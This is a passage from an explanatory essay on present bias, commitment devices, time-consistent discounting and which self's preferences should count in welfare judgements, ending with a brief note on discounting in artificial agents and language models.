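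The behaviour of John's clients fits this explanation. Among clients with the same degree of inconsistency, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open the account, but when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This may also explain why information reduced demand at the gym, since someone who learns how strong her bias is may realise that a weak contract won't be enough to overcome it. When John later let clients order the account for a second round, their responses suggested that many had taken it by mistake the first time.

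The offer still raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, after subtracting penalties and counting everyone who declined. An account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and her colleagues had tested, raised savings by 148 pesos. Its clients didn't have to choose a penalty, but 79% of them never made a second deposit. Similarly, Laibson's saver can't force a later self to save its wages.

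### Why markets sell so little commitment

If many people wanted to bind themselves, firms should be selling them ways to do it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, found only a few pure commitments that behavioural economists had not invented, including software that blocks the web and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. People in experiments often accept a restriction when it is free but seldom pay much for one. Frank Schilbach's study of drinkers in India is an exception. In that study, 49% chose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test when this cost them nothing, and 32% still did when it meant giving up money.

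Laibson had offered one explanation in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015). He models someone who must do a single task, such as joining a pension plan, and can choose when. The cost of the effort averages $20 but varies from day to day, and she learns each day's cost only when that day comes. Each day of delay costs another $5, roughly what a household earning $61,000 would lose in employer contributions. She has β = 0.7 and δ = 1. Before the first day, she can either bind herself to do the task on that day or let her later selves choose when to do it.

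Suppose the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40 on any given day. Someone without present bias would wait for a day when it costs less than $20, and effort and delay together would cost her $15 on average. The present-biased person waits for a day when it costs less than about $14.70, and her average total is about $16, so she loses only about a dollar by procrastinating. A deadline would make her worse off, raising her average cost to $20, because she would have to act on the first day even if the effort was costly then.

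With the same range of effort costs, a deadline is worth having if each day of delay costs her between about $11 and $37. Above that range, she acts at once without a deadline. Within it, she would pay at most about $2 for one. If she is partially naive and expects her future β to be 0.85, the range narrows to between $15 and $27, and she would pay at most 46 cents. Laibson guesses that arranging a commitment contract costs about $5 in trouble and fees, so she wouldn't arrange one in either case.

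The value of a deadline depends heavily on uncertainty. If the effort cost $20 every day and delay cost very little, a sophisticated person would pay up to $8.57 for a deadline and a partially naive person up to $3.53. Laibson concludes that a demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case". This is a considerable retreat from the 1997 model, which has no uncertainty and no set-up cost. But his calculation covers only one chore, and he leaves open whether commitment is worth more in other settings.

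Laibson's 2018 lecture adds that people get a great deal of commitment without seeking it out. Employers set deadlines and demand progress reports, colleges require attendance, and mortgages make borrowers repay principal on schedule. Yet none of these institutions advertises that it will restrict people's freedom, although the restrictions would appeal to sophisticated customers and workers. If these people were naive instead, exploiting them would seem more profitable than helping them.

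His solution is that naive people often choose an employer by its reputation. Suppose effort e costs e²/2 today and brings a reward of e tomorrow. A worker plans to exert effort of 1 but exerts only β when the day comes. With β = 0.7, her net benefit is 0.455 instead of 0.5. She sees no need for a strict employer, but a firm whose deadlines make people work as they had planned will have more satisfied staff. If she asks the staff at each firm how they like their jobs, she will choose the strict firm, which has no reason to mention its deadlines.

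The explanation only works if people are naive about their own present bias, and Laibson cites evidence that they are. In an online experiment by Annastasia Fedyk, participants had an average β of 0.82. They estimated other participants' β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, so they expected no present bias in themselves.

If Laibson is right, many people live under useful restrictions they never sought. But he points out that the reputation mechanism works badly for retirement saving. A worker can ask colleagues whether they like their jobs, but they won't know for decades whether the pension plan served them well. He regards this as a reason for governments to require saving through programmes such as Social Security. It also makes it hard for reputation to explain why people hold pensions, which were among the golden eggs in his 1997 paper.

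### When savers can borrow around the lock

Even a saver who fully understands her present bias may gain nothing from an illiquid asset. Maxted (2025), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, argues that present bias can be very harmful and that individuals can do little about it with financial commitment devices. He calls this the present-bias dilemma.

Maxted's saver has a liquid account, an illiquid asset and access to credit, possibly at a very high interest rate. If she moves more money into the illiquid asset, her later selves can still overspend by running down the liquid account or borrowing. Maxted's 2023 draft compares this to a game of Whack-a-Mole. In his model, a sophisticated saver consumes

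ρ/(ρ − (1 − β))

times as much as an unbiased person with the same wealth and income, where ρ is relative risk aversion. With β = 0.75 and ρ = 2, this is 2/1.75, or 14% more. The illiquid asset does not appear in the formula. A present-biased saver therefore has no special reason to buy it, and at any given level of wealth and income she puts exactly as much into it as an unbiased saver would.

The harm from her bias does not depend on the illiquid asset either. With these values, it is equivalent to a permanent 2% tax on her consumption. With β = 0.5, as Laibson and colleagues estimated, the equivalent tax is 11.1% if she is sophisticated and 17.2% if she is naive. A credit card with a punitive interest rate would not reduce the harm. She would borrow less, but she would pay a higher rate on what she still borrowed. Maxted proves that in his model such a penalty benefits her only if it would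 also benefit someone without present bias, who would never impose it on herself.

This seems to contradict Laibson's 1997 finding that savers lose when instantaneous credit arrives. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about borrowing limits. In the 1997 model, every self after the first spends up to a firm limit. Maxted assumes that savers can always borrow more, whether from a credit card, a pawnshop or a loan shark, at a price that may be very high but is finite. The 1997 welfare table measures what savers lose when the firm limit disappears, a loss that doesn't arise in Maxted's model because his savers have no such limit.

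The two models also differ in how long the present lasts. Suppose a self with β = 0.8 can borrow at 25% a year. If the present lasts a year, the self values the $1.25 repayment on each borrowed dollar at 0.8 × $1.25 = $1, so it gains nothing by borrowing. If the present lasts a day, the interest is only 0.06%, but the self still discounts the repayment by 20%. High interest rates therefore deter borrowing much less when the present is short. Maxted uses the limiting case, in which the present lasts only an instant, and cites experiments in which it ends within hours or days.

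Maxted's choice of period also changes how welfare is measured. Laibson's welfare table counts the current self's burst of spending as a gain. In Maxted's model, no self lasts long enough for its own spending to matter to the total, so every self ranks policies the same way. This makes the welfare comparison cleaner, but it is the lack of a firm borrowing limit that makes the illiquid asset useless.

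For Americans with credit cards, Maxted's assumption is the more realistic one. Many of the households that Laibson and colleagues studied ran up card debt despite having illiquid wealth. It is less clear that the assumption holds for people who have little access to credit or refuse on principle to use it. Maxted accepts that firm personal rules could act like a borrowing limit and make commitment effective again. John's results also give some reason for caution about the assumption. If clients had borrowed to get around their savings plans, their debts should have grown, but John's imprecise estimates suggest that the largest loans shrank.

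An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving some people a locked account with enough money in it to matter, then tracking all their savings and debts for several years. If they borrowed more or drained other accounts by as much as they had locked away, Maxted would be right that the lock doesn't really restrain them. If their total wealth rose and stayed higher, the lock would be working as Laibson described in 1997. To learn whether people choose the lock for that reason, the researchers would also need to measure beforehand how much present bias each person expects to have. If so, those who expect more should choose the stricter lock, pay something for it, and choose it again after using it.

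## Is a self-binding agent incoherent, and which self should count?

Someone who pays to restrict her own later choices seems to be working against herself. Economists disagree about whether her preferences must be inconsistent, and those who think so usually base their argument on how she discounts the future.

### Why only a constant rate keeps plans stable

Let D(k) be the weight a person puts on utility k periods away, and suppose she uses the same weights at every date. At date 0 she compares a benefit at date t with another at date t + 1, and her choice depends on the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t). When date t arrives, the same benefits are zero and one period away, so her choice depends on D(1)/D(0). If the two ratios differ, there is some pair of benefits that she will rank one way now and the other way later. Her plans are therefore stable only if

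D(t + 1)/D(t) = D(1)/D(0) for every t.

If D(0) = 1 and D(1) = δ, a constant ratio between successive weights requires D(2) = δ², D(3) = δ³, and so on, which is exponential discounting. With beta-delta weights, the first ratio is βδ and all the others are δ. The person disagrees with her earlier selves only about the tradeoff between the present and the next period, but the disagreement recurs because every date she plans for eventually becomes the present.

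The argument fails if the weights depend on calendar dates rather than delays. A woman who always gives triple weight to the year she turns forty does not discount exponentially, but she never changes her mind. Ericson and Laibson note that exponential discounting is sufficient for consistent preferences but not necessary.

### Paying to swap, and paying to swap back

The person with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 preferred 130 units of utility at date 2 to 100 at date 1, until date 1 came. If she owns a claim to the 100, a dealer could offer to exchange it for a claim to the 130. At date 0 she values the two claims at 60 and 78, so she would pay up to 18 units for the exchange. At date 1 she values them at 100 and 78, so she would pay up to 22 to reverse it. If the dealer charges 5 each time and she is naive, she pays twice and ends up with her original claim, 10 units poorer. Her selves at both dates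 would have been better off if she had never dealt with him.

Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump and often treat it as proof that the victim's preferences are incoherent. This pump stops after two fees, because she then consumes the 100. It also doesn't work on a sophisticated person, who foresees that she would reverse the exchange. She refuses it unless it is binding, in which case she would pay up to 18 for it. The dealer can make it binding by charging a reversal fee above 22.

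Strotz described all of these responses. The naive person, whom Strotz called a spendthrift, replans at each date. The person who buys the binding exchange precommits. If no binding exchange is on offer, she keeps the 100, which is an example of what Strotz called consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those she will carry out. Laibson's saver precommits her wealth and plans consistently around the wages she can't lock up.

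Strotz thought precommitment was perfectly rational. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. In his view, a person in conflict with her future selves is irrational only if she fails to take the conflict into account.

Still, someone without present bias would get the 130 through an ordinary reversible exchange and would have no reason to pay extra for a binding one. The biased person's payment for the restriction is a cost of her bias. Paying it is also sensible, because without the restriction her date 0 self holds a claim she values at 60 instead of 78. The payment is therefore evidence of a conflict between her selves, but not of a mistake in her reasoning.

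*Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025) goes further and shows that a beta-delta discounter can satisfy formal conditions of coherence. For example, these rule out accepting a sure loss and require her to accept anything better than a gamble she already accepts. But the conditions apply to one date at a time. The naive person satisfies them at date 0 and at date 1, and still loses 10 units to the dealer. The result shows that present bias is compatible with coherence at each date, which few people had denied, but leaves open whether coherence should also hold between dates.

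### A consistent preference for fewer options

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, reject the assumption that a person who wants commitment must change her preferences over time. Their decision-maker has one stable ranking, but it ranks menus instead of single options. She chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

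where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The function u gives the value of an option when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses.

Suppose that a vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 1, and a hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If both are available, u + v is 11 for the vegetarian dish and 9 for the hamburger, so she chooses the vegetarian dish. Subtracting the hamburger's v makes the menu worth 11 − 5 = 6. She would give up as much as 4 units of utility to have the hamburger removed, even though she would not eat it. If her craving is stronger, with v = 9 for the hamburger, she chooses the hamburger. The menu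 is then worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as the menu with only the hamburger.

The present-bias theory and Gul and Pesendorfer's theory differ when a craving is weak enough to resist. Someone with present bias pays for a restriction only if it will change what she does. Gul and Pesendorfer's decision-maker will also pay for one that only spares her the effort of resisting. Ericson and Laibson point to evidence that some people make commitments that don't affect their choices.

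*Temptation and commitment*, by Orazio Attanasio, Agnes Kovacs and Patrick Moran, uses temptation preferences to explain the demand for illiquid assets. Money in a current account tempts its owner every day because she could spend it, while money tied up in a house does not. She may therefore accept a lower return on the house, even if she would not have spent the money in the current account. Laibson's saver would see no benefit in locking up money that her later selves would save anyway.

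One could object that Gul and Pesendorfer get consistency by redefining the options. In their model, a vegetarian dish eaten when a hamburger is available is a different and worse option than the same dish eaten when no hamburger is available. The objection has some force when temptation is overwhelming, because they acknowledge that their decision-maker then behaves exactly as Strotz's does. It has less force when temptation is weak, because the redefinition then leads to a prediction that present bias doesn't make. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they add that in finite settings their approach covers all the behaviour that inconsistent preferences can generate, and also allows for self-control.

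Gul and Pesendorfer's theory assumes that only the most tempting option on a menu matters, so adding a second, slightly less tempting dessert does no further harm. They accept that temptations might accumulate or vary unpredictably, but leave out these possibilities to stay close to standard theory.

### Personal rules

People also resist temptation without removing it. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) argues that economists' models don't explain how someone can fully consider a temptation and still refuse it. Committing in advance is easier to explain, and even some pigeons do it. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, they pecked a key to avoid a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

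Ainslie's explanation is self-prediction. A person treats today's choice as evidence of how she will make similar choices later. If she gives in now, she expects to give in next time too, and so to lose the whole series of later rewards. Her successive selves are then in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better if all cooperate but is tempted to make an exception for itself.

For example, suppose the person with β = 0.6 expects to choose between 100 at once and 130 one period later on three occasions, starting now. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the 100, because the 130 is worth only 78 to her. But if she believes she will repeat today's choice on the other two occasions, taking the smaller reward is worth 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 and waiting is worth 78 + 78 + 78 = 234, so she waits without having to lock anything away.

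This calculation uses beta-delta weights, so the formula doesn't rule out personal rules. Ainslie argues that a true hyperbola explains them better because it gives more weight to distant rewards, which raises the stakes of each test case. But in Laibson's 1997 model, today's choice can affect what later selves do only through the wealth it leaves them. The model also has a known last date, which would undermine a personal rule. On the last occasion there are no later rewards to protect, so the person takes the 100, and if she foresees this, the rule unravels backwards as the forced-saving contracts did. A sophisticated person can keep such a rule only if no occasion is certain to be the last.

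Ainslie also has evidence against the beta-delta formula. Some subjects preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, but did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. β can't explain this reversal because none of the rewards is immediate. But the evidence concerns money, so it has the weakness that O'Donoghue and Rabin identified in money experiments.

The case for self-prediction is less well tested. Ainslie admits that researchers have neglected his claim that people become more patient when they see a choice as one of a series. He also accepts that his theory can't predict a single choice from a person's incentives, because her choice depends on what she expects of herself, and more than one expectation can be self-fulfilling. Laibson ran into the same problem in 1994. This is a serious drawback in a theory of saving, but a person who can make and keep her own rules has less need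 of illiquid assets to commit her to saving.

### Commitment and inconsistency can come apart

Ericson and Laibson sort these and other theories by whether preferences are consistent and whether the person wants commitment. People can be more impatient about the present than about the future under every theory in their table except exponential discounting, which they include for comparison.

| | Consistent preferences | Inconsistent preferences |
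|---|---|---|
| Wants commitment | Temptation; a patient long-run self struggling with impulsive short-run selves | Present bias with at least some sophistication; other forms of hyperbolic discounting |
| Doesn't want commitment | Exponential discounting; a real risk that future rewards will be lost; some forms of myopia | Fully naive present bias; distorted perception of time; other forms of myopia |

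The risk of losing a reward can look much like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a firm promises someone a payment, and she thinks it equally likely that the firm is sound and that it has a 50% chance of collapsing each year. The payment then has a 75% chance of arriving if it is due in one year, 62.5% in two and 56.25% in three. Her discount rate is therefore 25% for the first year, about 17% for the second and 10% for the third.

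But she doesn't change her plans, so she has no reason to bind herself. If the firm survives the first year, she raises her estimate of the probability that it is sound to two-thirds and discounts the coming year by 17%, as she had planned. She has learned from the firm's survival, so she doesn't apply the original weights afresh at each date.

People in the opposite corner of the table have preferences that change, but they don't want commitment. For example, someone who perceives a day's delay as longer when it starts now than when it starts next month will make inconsistent choices. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion. A person who notices the illusion will try to correct her judgement instead of restricting her options.

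Paying to restrict oneself and having inconsistent preferences are therefore separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Only commitment is, in principle, visible in people's choices. To find out whether preferences are consistent, researchers have to ask people what they would want in various future circumstances and compare the answers with what they want when those circumstances arise.

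Even commitment can be hard to recognise. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a shopper who buys snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper. She may be protecting herself from overeating at home, or she may wrongly expect not to want more. They add that some people might commit themselves to shape their own expectations, for instance because they enjoy looking forward to something.

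### Which self should count?

If a saver's selves disagree, an economist has to decide whose preferences to use when judging whether a lock makes the saver better off. In the earlier three-date example, self 1 valued the lock at 1.8% of wealth, but self 2 would need 3.2% more than it inherits to accept the lock. With β set to 1, so that all three dates count equally, the lock is worth 2.2% of wealth.

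O'Donoghue and Rabin favour this last standard, which they call long-run utility and which always gives a definite answer. It ranks the three dates as the person herself does at any earlier date, when β cancels, so it reflects the preference that remains after each bout of impatience passes.

The objection to the long-run standard is that nobody holds its preferences about her own present. By that standard, the saver should consume equally at all three dates, but self 1 would need another 3.2% of wealth to prefer that plan to the locked one it chose. The standard therefore supports restraining self 1 against its wishes, even though self 1 bought the lock. It also treats any extra weight on the present as an error. Ericson and Laibson avoid "present bias" as a general label because calling the behaviour a bias prejudges whether it is a mistake.

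In the welfare table of his 1997 paper, Laibson judged by the current self, which avoids overruling the person making the decision. Economists normally defer to people's choices in this way. But when someone plans in March to save in April and then spends the money in April, she has made two choices, and deferring to her doesn't settle which to respect. The verdict on the lock depends on whether the economist uses self 1's preferences or self 2's.

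A third standard, the Pareto criterion, approves a change only if at least one self gains and none loses. Economists use it when comparing different people, and it suits Strotz's view of the problem because he compared the person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, but each year he dies and the next brother, who has his own favourites, takes over. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle of letting people judge their own interests, has no meaning here because there is no single consumer.

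The Pareto criterion doesn't favour any self, but it often can't rank outcomes. In the three-date example, it can't determine whether the lock is an improvement, because self 1 gains and self 2 loses. Ericson and Laibson describe a related proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which never overrules a choice and so sometimes can't rank two outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer regard this as a weakness of the whole approach. They argue that if a person consists of several selves with different preferences, removing an option can never be a clear improvement. In their own model it can be, because there is only one preference to satisfy. When temptation is overwhelming, their model and the multiple-selves model describe the same behaviour but have different implications for welfare, so a person's choices can't show which model is right about welfare.

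O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that the long-run and Pareto standards often agree. They agree on personal rules, for example. If the choice between 100 and 130 keeps coming up and there is no last occasion, every self prefers always waiting to always giving in, because each gives up 22 by waiting today but gains 18 on every later occasion. The standards disagree when one self bears the whole cost, as self 2 does under the lock.

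For saving policy, the long-run standard is the most defensible of the three if it applies to decisions made well in advance. Strotz suggested something similar on practical grounds. He would trust a person today to decide how much to save and spend for the rest of her life, starting a couple of years from now. Such a plan uses her own judgement and is made far enough ahead that β cancels. It doesn't justify an outsider restricting what she spends today, and it allows for her learning something in the meantime that gives her a good reason to change it.

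### Artificial agents

Computer scientists face a similar problem when choosing how an artificial agent should discount rewards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent's plans are stable in every environment only if its weights on the remaining dates always keep the same proportions. In their example, an agent counts only the current step and the next, and can stop for a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 after that, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects a reward. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman designed algorithms that infer what people value from their choices while allowing for time-inconsistent discounting. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to the choices of language models and found that all the models tested discounted delayed money more steeply than humans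 do. Steep discounting alone is not inconsistent, since an exponential discounter can be just as impatient.
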